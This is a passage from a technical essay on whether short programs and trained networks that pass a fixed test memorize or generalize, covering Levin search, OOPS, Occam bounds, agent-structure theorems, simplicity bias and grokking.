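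Gwern's program is general even though much of it is a table, because it can calculate positions it hasn't stored. If the stored cases cover every question on a fixed test, the part that calculates only adds length, and a search for simple programs will select a version without it. The search will keep that part if it is shorter than the stored answers to the test's rare questions would be.

### A fixed budget for computing

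Training a neural network penalizes slow computation differently. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) describes the network as a computation with a fixed budget, for instance 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to get the best results within this budget. Generating and comparing many candidate answers uses part of the budget, and the post argues that a better set of direct rules could often make better use of it.

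According to the post, human programmers tend to look for the shortest code that solves a problem. With no time limit, this often leads to brute force. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order. Little in training favors this kind of program, because it saves no computation and the budget allows for many parameters. Training might instead find "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

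The post makes exceptions for domains without shortcuts, such as random mazes, where a network might well learn to search. Hubinger showed what would follow if learning or search were the solution that needed the fewest resources. The post doesn't dispute this reasoning, but it denies that they usually are. In the comments, John Wentworth objected that the post's idea of search was too narrow. People solve hard problems mainly by breaking them into smaller ones and using analogies, and Wentworth counts this as search even though it involves comparing few complete solutions. The post's author replied that it would be strange to call Gauss–Jordan elimination search, because it computes its answer without comparing any candidates. Gauss–Jordan elimination is closely related to the method for solving linear equations in the reply to Demski.

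If the author is right, a fixed budget makes brute-force search less likely but doesn't necessarily lead to memorization. The result could be a fast general rule, a bundle of heuristics that fails on unfamiliar questions, or a table that fills the available parameters. Finding out which of these occurs requires experiments on trained networks, including the "double descent" experiments that Hubinger cites as evidence against speed priors.

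### Can a small circuit solve every puzzle?

Shannon's counting argument proves that nearly all functions need huge circuits, but it doesn't identify any of them. For explicitly described functions, the best proven lower bound as of 2021 was barely above 3 × m gates for m input bits, according to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits*. For 20 bits, that is about 60 gates, while most functions need more than 50,000. A test's author therefore has little hope of proving that the task needs a large general circuit.

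Complexity theorists have indirect evidence about one important kind of question, the satisfiability problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from AND, OR, NOT and variables that can be true or false. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^v trials for v variables. For each formula length, there could conceivably be a much smaller circuit that gives the right answer for every formula of that length, perhaps because it contains well-chosen facts that no one knows how to find. "Small" here means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

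Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if satisfiability had small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy classifies problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". Satisfiability is the question of whether something exists, so it doesn't alternate. Apparently harder problems do, such as whether there is a move in a game such that for every reply there is a winning answer. If the hierarchy collapsed, two alternating parts would be enough to state any problem in it.

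Beame and Sabharwal's proof starts with a statement of the form "for every y there is a z that passes a fast check". If a small circuit can solve satisfiability problems, the statement can be rewritten as "there is a circuit that, for every y, leads to a z that passes". The circuit builds z one bit at a time by testing whether each choice can still be completed. A final check of z ensures that a faulty circuit can't make a false statement look true. The rewritten statement puts "there is" before "for every", and repeating this exchange removes the extra alternations between the two.

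Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses, so they also doubt that small circuits for satisfiability exist, though nobody has proved them right. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it is still unknown whether problems that are hard in the worst case remain hard on typical inputs. This matters because a test might contain only typical inputs.

Suppose the doubters are right and the test has 1,000 formulas. The table needs gates to recognize the formulas and store their answers, and the number of gates grows at most in proportion to the formulas' length. The size of the general circuit isn't bounded by any fixed power of that length, so for some long enough formulas the table is smaller. A search that ranks programs by length alone could prefer a general program on the same test, because a program that tries every assignment might take only a few hundred bits,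 while 1,000 patternless answers take 1,000 bits to store.

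## What universal search returns, in theory and in experiments

A program that tries every assignment of a formula's variables may be short, but a search still has to find it. The program a search returns depends partly on how the search divides its time among programs and on what it checks before it stops. Levin search divides its time so that, for problems with quickly checkable answers, no other method can be faster by more than a constant factor. Researchers have run small versions of it since the 1990s.

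### One search, phase by phase

cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, one of a set of reimplemented AI experiments, is small enough to follow from start to finish. It looks for a program that counts the ones in a string of 100 bits. The test consists of three strings, with 25, 50 and 75 ones. The programming language has eight instructions, so each takes three bits to write. In phase k, the search does the following:

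1. It runs each program of L bits for at most 2^(k−L) steps on each string.
2. It compares the program's outputs with the three right answers.
3. If all three match, it stops and returns the program. If no program passes, it moves on to phase k + 1, which doubles every program's time.

The winning program has five instructions, or 15 bits. It starts a total at 0 and adds each bit of the string to it in turn, which takes 402 steps for a 100-bit string. The search cuts the program off in phase 23, which allows it only 256 steps, but it passes in phase 24, which allows 512. The whole search took about a second and tried 770,603 programs, counting repeats. The winning program then gave the right answer for all 200 new strings.

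Solomonoff gives a short argument for the time bound in his working notes *LevinSearch79* (1979). If the programs' shares of the time add up to at most 1, a phase can't take longer than its budget. The budget doubles with each phase, so all the earlier phases together take less time than the last one. Apart from a small factor, the search therefore takes at most 2^L times as long as running a successful L-bit program and checking its answer.

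The check is essential because a program can print anything. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that Levin search is only effective if checking is fast, as it is for the factors of a number. He also describes a simpler scheme by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that ignores program length. The first program in a list gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Levin search is one of the programs in the list, so the simpler scheme is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, though a large one.

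### A verified answer to one problem

Levin search guarantees a verified answer to one problem, so it accepts any program that prints a correct answer. If the problem is to find a factor of 8,051, a program that just prints 83 passes the check, even though it can't factor numbers.

Levin search can also find a program that prints the answer before one that computes it on much harder problems. The smaller factor of a 1,000-bit number has at most 500 bits, so a program of little more than 500 bits can print it almost immediately. Suppose the best factoring method takes 5,000 bits to write. Levin search would find the printing program first, although the search would be impractically long. It would find the factoring method first only if the factor's length in bits exceeded the method's length plus the logarithm of its running time. This is the familiar crossover between memorized answers and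 a general program, for a test with one question.

The search procedure as a whole is general because it can start again on any other number. The program it finds for one number may not work on others, and the optimality theorem doesn't require it to.

If the problem is to find a program that passes a fixed test, universal search checks each candidate by running it on all the questions. The theorem limits how long the search takes to find a program that passes. It guarantees nothing about questions outside the test, so whether the program it finds generalizes depends on which passing programs are short and fast in the chosen language.

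### Network weights from three examples

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber used a probabilistic version of Levin search to find the weights of a very simple neural network. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) describes his experiments and repeats two of them with a version of the search that tries programs in a fixed order. The network has 100 binary inputs, and its output is their weighted sum. Using only three examples, the search looks for a program that writes the 100 weights.

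In the first task, the output should be the number of inputs that are on, so every weight has to be 1. In the second, the output should be the sum of the positions of those inputs, so the first weight has to be 1, the second 2, and so on up to 100.

Three examples give three equations for 100 unknown weights, and infinitely many sets of weights satisfy them. Gradient descent changes a weight only if its input is on in at least one example. If each input is on half the time, about one weight in eight never changes.

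Piepenbrock and Brugman's search found the same solutions as Schmidhuber's. For the counting task, it ran 74 programs of up to four numbers each, where a number can stand for an instruction or a memory address. The two programs that fit the examples both set every weight to 1. For the position task, it ran 34,341 programs of up to eight numbers. The only one that fit the examples used a loop to write the weights 1 to 100, adding 1 each time.

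Every program that fit the three examples also worked on all other inputs, because these general programs are tiny. Specifying one of 34,341 programs takes about 15 bits, while storing three position sums between 0 and 5,050 takes about 37. For the counting task, the program takes about 6 bits and the three answers about 20. Three examples therefore put both tests past the crossover, where a general program is shorter than the stored answers.

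This result depends heavily on the programming language. One of the two counting programs repeatedly copies the number at address 0 into the weights. That number is 1 because the program starts with the output instruction, whose code happens to be 1. If the code had been 5, the same program would have set every weight to 5.

Piepenbrock and Brugman also repeated the position task with a different output instruction, which must specify the weight to change. cybertronai's *levin-add-positions* uses a third language, with six instructions. It searches for a program that computes the sum directly and automatically runs each program once per input, supplying the input's value and position.

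| Language for the position task | Length of the winner | Programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| 13 instructions, weights written in order | 8 numbers | 16,733 |
| 13 instructions, each weight addressed separately | 9 numbers | 69,349 |
| 6 instructions, with a built-in loop | 3 instructions | 58 |

All three searches found general solutions, but the number of programs they tried differed by a factor of more than a thousand. In cybertronai's language for the counting task, a lookup table would also be awkward to write, because no instruction compares a new string with a stored one.

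In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later tried a language that describes the weights by frequencies, much as a sound can be described by its tones. They considered it more natural and often more practical than an assembler-like language. Changing the language also changes which sets of weights count as simple.

### Patching a program, or starting again

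Schmidhuber went on to apply Levin search to a series of tasks. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, calls the method OOPS, after the title. For each new task, it starts with a small time limit and does the following:

1. It spends up to half the time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and add new instructions at the end. It tests them only on the newest task.
2. It spends up to the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve every task so far.
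3. If nothing succeeds, it doubles the limit and tries again. Otherwise, it stores the successful program permanently, and later programs can copy or call it.

Extending a program can't break its solutions to earlier tasks, because the old code solves those tasks before reaching the new instructions. An extended program can therefore become a list of special cases, with each addition used only for tasks that the previous code failed to solve.

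In the first experiment, a program receives a number n and has to write n ones followed by n twos, such as 111222 for n = 3. There are 30 tasks, and the program for task n has to handle every number from 1 to n. OOPS tests the output after every instruction and counts a number as solved as soon as the output is right, so a program doesn't have to stop on its own.

| Numbers handled | Total steps so far | How OOPS got the program | Instructions |
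|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480,000 | Fresh | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 million | Extension | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 100 million | Extension | 11 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.85 billion | Extension | 19 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 billion | Extension | About 25 |
| 1 to 6 | 30.7 billion | Fresh | 5 |

The final program is recursive. If n is 0, it does nothing. Otherwise, it writes a 1, calls itself with n reduced by one, and then writes a 2. It works for every n, and OOPS used it to solve the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. The search for it had taken roughly a third of a day on a 1.5 GHz computer.

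This five-instruction program would also have passed the second task, and it is shorter than the six-instruction program that OOPS chose. The longer program took less time to find because it was an extension whose first two instructions were already in place, so the search only had to find four more. On the later tasks, an extension could also raise the probabilities of the instructions that followed it. At n = 6, writing out the answer takes twelve instructions, and finding a new five-instruction program took less time than finding an extension that worked.

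If the test had ended at n = 5, OOPS would have returned a cheat about five times as long as the general program. A search that ranked complete programs by length would not have chosen it. The search procedure can therefore favour memorization even when the general program is shorter, because reaching a long program through small changes may be easier than finding a short one from scratch.

In his notes from 1979, Solomonoff considered a similar choice between requiring a new program to solve only the latest problem and requiring it to solve all the problems so far. He first preferred requiring it to solve them all. Two months later, he added that the new program need not work well on the early problems, because their solutions were already known. Schmidhuber likewise notes that testing on the newest task is enough if the aim is just to solve one task after another. If programs were tested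 only on the newest task, a separate program for each n would be enough, and the recursive program would lose much of its advantage.

### Towers of Hanoi

OOPS next searched for programs to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and more than a billion for thirty. There were again 30 tasks, and the program for task n had to solve every puzzle with up to n disks.

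The standard general solution is recursive. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. The code stays the same length however many disks there are, while a stored list of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk.

OOPS solved the one-disk puzzle in less than a millisecond with a single instruction that moves a disk. More than a day into the whole experiment, it found a program of eight instructions for one and two disks, which Schmidhuber calls "somewhat bizarre". After about three days, it found a new program of ten instructions that solved the puzzles with one, two and three disks. This program works for any number of disks, and OOPS reused it for the other 27 tasks. The complete run, including the ones and twos, took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

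Much of this success depended on Schmidhuber's choice of instructions. The language had 73 of them, including five made for these two problems. Of these five, two wrote a 1 or a 2, one moved a disk, and two exchanged the roles of pegs. The recursive program for ones and twos has no separate instructions for checking whether n is 0 or subtracting one from it, because the instructions for defining and calling a procedure do both.

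Schmidhuber also raised the starting probabilities of some instructions by hand, including those that produce small numbers, which a program needs in order to refer to the task-specific instructions. Another boosted instruction raises the probabilities of all the instructions in an earlier program. He changed some of these boosts when OOPS moved from the first problem to the second.

The Hanoi solver uses this last instruction. Its first three instructions boost everything in the recursive program for ones and twos, and the other seven solve the puzzle, using three of the same instructions. Schmidhuber calculated the probability of finding the solver under different conditions, which can be converted into bits:

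| Starting conditions | Probability of the solver | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set boosts and the earlier program | 9.3 × 10^-11 | 33 bits |
| Hand-set boosts alone | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 44 bits |
| No boosts | 9 × 10^-14 | 43 bits |
| Only the seven instructions needed, all equally likely | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 20 bits |

The hand-set boosts alone would have made the solver slightly less likely. They helped because they made the earlier program easy to reuse. Schmidhuber estimated that this reuse made the search about 1,000 times faster and saved several years. Without practice on the ones and twos, OOPS had not got beyond three disks in a week. With hindsight, removing the other 66 instructions would have helped far more than the practice did.

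This is a practical example of dependence on the reference computer. The solver's length ranges from 20 to 44 bits depending on the starting conditions, and each extra bit roughly doubles the search time. The experiment shows that a fixed test of three puzzles can be enough to select a general program, provided the language makes that program very short.

Longer programs soon become impractical to find this way. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer as massive as the sun, operating at the physical limits of computation, might take a minute to find an extra 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. He expected programs with 300 extra bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

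A blind search for a program containing every answer to GPQA Diamond, whose key takes up to 396 bits, would fail because of the same limit. If the search instead got the questions one at a time and could add each answer with 20 bits of new code, it would have to try about a million extensions per question, or roughly 200 million for all 198 questions, which an ordinary computer could manage.

Memorizing answers one at a time takes work proportional to the number of questions, while the work of finding a general program doubles with each bit of the program's length. The exceptions are when the general program can also be built in useful stages, or when the search starts with much better guesses, as searches guided by language models do. A search that builds on its own partial successes can therefore return memorized answers even when the test has so many questions that a general program would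 be much shorter.

### Accepting only programs with a proof

Hutter's 2002 method keeps the idea of searching through all programs but replaces the test with a proof. It starts from a formal specification of a function, which can be a slow program that computes it. The method then runs three processes at the same time:

1. A tenth of the computing time goes to listing all possible proofs. If a proof shows that a program always gives the output the specification requires, and never takes longer than some stated time limit, the program goes on a list.
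2. Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the current question.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the listed program with the lowest known limit. The method repeatedly doubles the time it allows and switches to a faster program when it finds one.

This excludes every cheat. No sound proof can show, for example, that the five-row addition table or the eight-bit counter adds all whole numbers.

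A general program qualifies only if someone can prove that it is correct. It also needs a proven time limit that is quick to calculate, or the guarantee becomes much weaker. Hutter argues that these conditions are often mild in practice, because people who invent algorithms for well-specified problems usually prove that they work.

If a proven program takes at most t steps on a question, Hutter's method takes at most

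5 × t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

steps. The factor of 5 is the same for every problem. The numbers c and d don't depend on the question, but they are enormous. The first grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and the second with the combined length of the program and its time-limit calculation. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula makes c larger than 10^300. Levin search multiplies the running time by a huge factor, whereas Hutter's method mainly adds a huge delay at the start, which makes no practical difference when neither would finish.

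Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The standard method takes about 2 × n^3 steps, and Volker Strassen's faster method takes a number proportional to about n^2.81. Given the standard method as its specification, Hutter's procedure would take at most five times as many steps as Strassen's method on large enough matrices. The same limit would hold for any faster method with a proof, including one that nobody had found.

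Hutter wondered in 2002 whether two n × n matrices could be multiplied in about n^2 × log(n) steps. Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, rules this out by showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Hutter's procedure would use the new methods that approach this exponent without needing any changes, but only on matrices far too large for any computer.

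The procedure is short because it consists of a fixed search program and the specification. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function, ignoring constant factors and delays, is also among the shortest that provably compute it. For a formally specified ability, the general program's length g can't be much larger than the length of the specification, even if the program has to be fast on large inputs.

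But the guarantee depends on having a specification, and Hutter states that the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Addition, matrix multiplication and perfect play in Go have exact definitions. Nobody has a formal definition of answering chemistry questions well or of coping in an arbitrary world as well as a human does. Someone could use the test's answer key as the specification, but then a lookup table would satisfy it, and the method would have a proof that the table was correct.

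## What a short passing program guarantees on new questions

Most abilities have no formal specification, so nobody can prove that a program has them. But if a program passes a test whose questions are a random sample, the program's length limits how often it will be wrong on new questions. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published this result in 1987 in *Occam's Razor*.

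### Counting the programs that pass by luck

Suppose a source produces random questions, each independent of the others, and the first m of them form the test. A program of l bits answers them all correctly. Its error rate is the share of further questions from the same source that it gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − d, the error rate is at most

(l × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

The proof counts the programs that could pass by luck:

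1. A program with an error rate above e has a chance below 1 − e of answering a random question correctly. Its chance of passing the whole test is therefore below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−e × m).
2. There are 2^l programs of l bits. The chance that any program among them passes despite an error rate above e is below 2^l × exp(−e × m).
3. This product equals d when e is (l × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

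The argument covers all l-bit programs at once, so it doesn't matter how the search found the one that passed. It also works when the passing program's length isn't known in advance. Each program of L bits then gets a share of the permitted risk equal to d × 2^-L. The weights 2^-L add up to at most 1 on the usual reference computers, so the total risk is still at most d.

The table shows the limit for a test of 10,000 questions and d = 0.01. Step 1 replaces (1 − e)^m with a slightly larger number to simplify the formula. Without that replacement, the limit is about 1 − 2^(−l/m), which is a little lower for short programs and much lower for long ones.

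| Program length | Limit from the formula | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 bits | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 10,000 bits | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| 20,000 bits | 138.7% | 75.0% |

Requiring more certainty by reducing d from one in a hundred to one in a million raises each limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the answer key takes 10,000 bits. A program of that length could store the whole key and toss a coin on any question outside it, so it would get those wrong half the time. The sharper limit at 10,000 bits is also 50%. With four options, the key takes 20,000 bits, and the limit and the error rate of guessing are both 75%. In general, the limit for a program as long as the key equals the error rate of guessing, so only a shorter program is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

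Unlike the limit in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, this count includes retrieval structures and every other way of compressing stored answers. For a million-bit program, the Occam bound therefore guarantees better-than-chance accuracy on new questions only if the test has more than about a million yes-or-no questions.

A million questions is also the crossover point for a general program of a million bits. A search that ranks programs by length may start to select the general program there, but its length alone guarantees very little. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the test would need about 69 million questions. (The term l × ln 2 also appears in Solomonoff's bound, where it limits a total number of errors instead of a rate.)

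The bound is often far too pessimistic. The 100-bit rule that gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers right needs a list of exceptions that brings the total to 564 bits. The sharper limit on the error rate is then about 33%, although the rule is probably wrong only about 10% of the time. In an extreme case, the 15-bit program that Piepenbrock and Brugman's search found for the position task passed on three examples and works on every input, but even if the examples had been random, the limit would be 99.3%. A long program that passes may also be perfect, but its bound is the same as that of a table of the same length.

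### The same source

The guarantee applies only to new questions from the source that produced the test. A short program may rely on a cue that works only for that source, such as a test author's habit of phrasing false answers in a certain way. The eight-bit counter would pass every test from a source whose sums never exceed 255. If a tenth of the questions from a new source have larger sums, the counter gets that tenth wrong.

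If the source of questions changes, but no question is more than ten times as common in the new source as in the old one, the error rate can grow at most tenfold. For the 100-bit program in the table, this limits the error rate to about 7.4%. If the new source produces questions that the old one never did, the program could get all of those questions wrong.

The proof also requires that each program's behaviour not depend on which questions are chosen for the test. A short command that downloads the answer key breaks this condition, because its behaviour depends on the test. A reference computer that someone designs after seeing the answers also breaks it. The theorem also doesn't cover a program that reproduces the author's random number generator and finds each answer by its place in the list, because such a program doesn't answer questions one at a time.

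### Chollet's generalization difficulty

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a measure for the case where the new questions differ from the old ones. His 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. One ingredient is a task's generalization difficulty. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes the formula, which in the notation for Kolmogorov complexity is

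K(S | T) / K(S).

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. S is the shortest program that reaches a required score at evaluation. The ratio is the number of bits needed to produce S from T, divided by the number needed to produce S from nothing. It is near 0 if T already contains almost everything in S, and near 1 if T is no help.

For example, suppose the evaluation consists of sums of any size, and the general addition rule takes 300 bits on a computer without built-in addition. Suppose also that the counter is slightly shorter than the rule, and that 30 bits are enough to remove the counter's restart after 255, which turns it into the rule.

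| Training questions | Shortest program that passes | Bits needed to get from it to the rule | Generalization difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sums | Five-row list | About 300 | About 1 |
| Thousands of sums up to 255 | Eight-bit counter | 30 | 0.1 |
| Thousands of sums of all sizes | Addition rule | Almost none | Near 0 |

The Occam bound gives the counter a good guarantee for sums up to 255 and none for larger sums. By Chollet's measure, the counter is also nearly the right program, while the list is no closer to the right program than an empty program is.

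Gurevich objects that the difficulty, a ratio of two complexities, depends on the reference computer. Changing computers alters each complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be large enough to change the ratio greatly. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, the difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. Such a language is easy to construct, for instance by requiring every program to start with the same million-bit header.

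One reply is to choose a fixed language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but adds that no computable function approximates Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed distance. He doubts that Chollet's approach needs this formalism, except as inspiration.

The objection holds for the ratio. The difference between the two lengths is more stable, and stays at 99 bits with the header. The Occam bound also depends on the reference computer, but it is true for any computer chosen before the test, and a poor choice only weakens the guarantee.

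Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, propose a version that computers can calculate. They write programs as networks of ready-made components, such as one that reads a file, and score a new program by how closely its structure matches a reference solution. They use this comparison to measure how far a task is from the closest training tasks. Their method needs a known solution to each task but doesn't need to run any programs, and its results depend on which components the language includes.

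### Must a competent program contain a model and a planner?

A low error rate describes what a program does, but not how it does it. Altair and his colleagues study the agent-like structure problem, which is whether a short program that performs well in many environments must contain something like a model of the world and a planner.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the theorem that John Wentworth hoped to prove. Under this theorem, a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states would very likely contain a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as, for example, the system gets larger.

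In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair imagines a scale on which an ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The hoped-for theorem would give a program's minimum score based on its length, running time and performance. This minimum should approach 1 as programs get shorter, run longer and perform closer to the ideal, provided the length limit still leaves room for a real agent. Altair doesn't call this a conjecture yet because nobody has defined the scale. A whole class of programs might also perform perfectly without any agent structure. Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting, partly because, as *Agent structure problem* explains, such programs could be useful without being as dangerous as agents.

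The general claim still appears to be open in late 2026, but researchers have proved several results about world models. The best-known older result is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a controller that always takes the same action can satisfy the theorem. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the result, but shows only that the best controller behaves as if it first worked out the system's state, whether or not it does so internally.

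Richens and colleagues proved a stronger theorem. Their agent receives goals of up to n steps in an environment with finitely many states, all visible and reachable. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. To find out what its behaviour implies about the environment, they offer it a choice between two goals. Both require trying an action 100 times, but one requires reaching a certain next state at most k times and the other requires reaching it more than k times. If the agent switches goals when k is about 30, the chance of reaching that state on each try must be about 30%.

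For a true probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode P to within about 0.02 if its goals have 10,001 steps. But agents that care only about the next step can be optimal without their choices revealing any of these probabilities.

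*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly see. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partly visible environments, but assumes the environment can restart.

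Nayebi (2026) shows in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that agents also need memory, even if they only have to perform well on average. For example, a robot might be in one of two rooms that look identical. Going forward leads to a charger 80% of the time in one room and 20% in the other, and the robot has to bet on whether it will find the charger. If it doesn't remember how it got there, it has to bet the same way in both rooms, and its average success rate falls at least 37.5% short of the best possible. If such cases make up a fifth of the evaluation, they alone give a robot without this memory an average shortfall of 7.5%, so any robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the rooms.

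What an agent must represent depends on the questions it faces. Nayebi proves that simple bets can't reveal the exact chance of success, because an agent makes the same bet whether that chance is 60% or 90%. Choices between the bet and lotteries with known odds do reveal it. Likewise, a fixed test can't force a program to make distinctions that none of the test's questions depend on.

### Tables with world models

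These theorems treat the agent as a black box, so they also apply to lookup tables. A table that lists a good action for every goal and history "contains" a world model in the same sense as a planner does, because anyone could extract the probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for an environment with n states and m possible actions carries n × log2(m) bits of information about that environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, exactly the length of a table with one action per state. The amount of information alone therefore can't distinguish a model of the environment from a memorized table of actions.

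In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross studies programs that are finite automata, machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. The programs face a series of ever-larger environments. A lookup table eventually runs out of entries and takes a default action from then on, so in the long run its total score grows no faster than that of a program that always takes this action. If a program's score grows faster than that of every program that always takes the same action, it can't be a table. Cross proves that its diagram of internal states must then contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions.

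That is real structure, but even a program that only checks whether the last symbol is 0 or 1 has it. Cross says the result is a long way from agent structure. The result also holds for automata with a simple form of extra memory, but extending it to Turing machines, and so to programs in general, remains future work. It depends on an endless supply of new environments or goals, because in a finite environment with a fixed, finite set of goals, some finite table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance.

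Counterexamples rule out the broadest versions of the claim. Giant tables refute any version with neither a limit on program length nor a growing set of environments or goals, and the program that follows the left-hand wall refutes any version that allows a narrow set of environments. Suppose this program takes 500 bits and solves 10,000 random loop-free mazes, and storing a route for each maze takes 100 bits. A table of routes would need a million bits, so the 500-bit program is not a table. By the Occam bound, with 99% confidence, it will fail on at most 3.5% of new mazes from the same source, even though it has no map of the maze and never compares two routes.

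## Memorizing and generalizing in trained networks

Levin search and its relatives try programs one by one, while neural network training repeatedly adjusts a single network. The network's parameters, or weights, can number in the billions and start at random values. Gradient descent changes all of them slightly at each step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a fixed set of examples. These training examples correspond to the fixed test, and held-out examples of the same kind to new questions.

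### Does training favor simple functions?

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can easily memorize training data with random labels. Such labels have no pattern, so a network that learns them for 50,000 images, with ten possible labels each, has stored about 166,000 bits of answers. With real labels, similar networks do well on images they haven't seen. Zhang's group asked why training finds a network that generalizes when one that memorizes would fit the data just as well. Varma, Shah and colleagues take up this question in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

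Part of the answer may be that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on functions that turn seven bits into a yes or no. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so its full table of answers is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions. The team gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times, recorded which function it computed each time, and estimated each function's complexity by compressing its table. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as a program's probability falls with its length under the length-based prior.

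They then weakened this bias by drawing the starting weights from a range eight times as wide. They trained networks with the strong bias and networks with the weak bias on 64 of the 128 answers, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the others. When the target function was simple, the networks with the strong bias generalized well, and those with the weak bias did much worse. Yet even under the weak bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

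That wasn't enough because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Under the strong bias, each function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit, so the functions at each level of complexity have about the same total probability. Under the weak bias, each function's probability falls more slowly, and training usually ended with a function more complex than the target.

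Gradient descent doesn't seem to be the main source of the bias toward simple functions. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that training finds roughly the same functions as drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that common architectures are biased toward slowly varying functions even without gradient descent. To a first approximation, training resembles sampling from the programs that fit the data, in proportion to their prior probability.

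The resemblance has limits. The compressed size of a table of answers is only a rough guide to program length, since a compressor misses patterns such as those in the output of a random number generator. Networks with either bias also did badly when the target was complex.

A preference for simple functions can also hurt performance. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the rule that determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, so that the network leaned towards more complex functions. This improved results on several kinds of task, including tasks with data in tables and tasks where networks tend to learn shortcuts. On images, the best rules they found were almost the same as the standard ones.

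*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a simple solution to it is probably a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. It suggests using a small network to detect such shortcuts in a dataset.

### Grokking

In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that first memorize their training data and much later switch to a general rule, a change now called grokking. The usual example is modular addition, in which sums start again from 0 at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Varma and colleagues set that number to 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and train small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on some of them. A network soon gets all its training questions right but most of the others wrong. If training continues for long enough, its accuracy on the other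 questions rises to 100%.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining rotations, which works for every pair. This mechanism kept growing gradually long after the network had memorized its training data, even though accuracy on new questions rose abruptly.

Varma and colleagues explain the switch by the cost of each solution in weights:

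1. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. Even when all the training answers are right, raising the scores of the right answers reduces the loss further, because the network becomes more confident.
2. Higher scores normally require larger weights. Weight decay, a common part of training, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.
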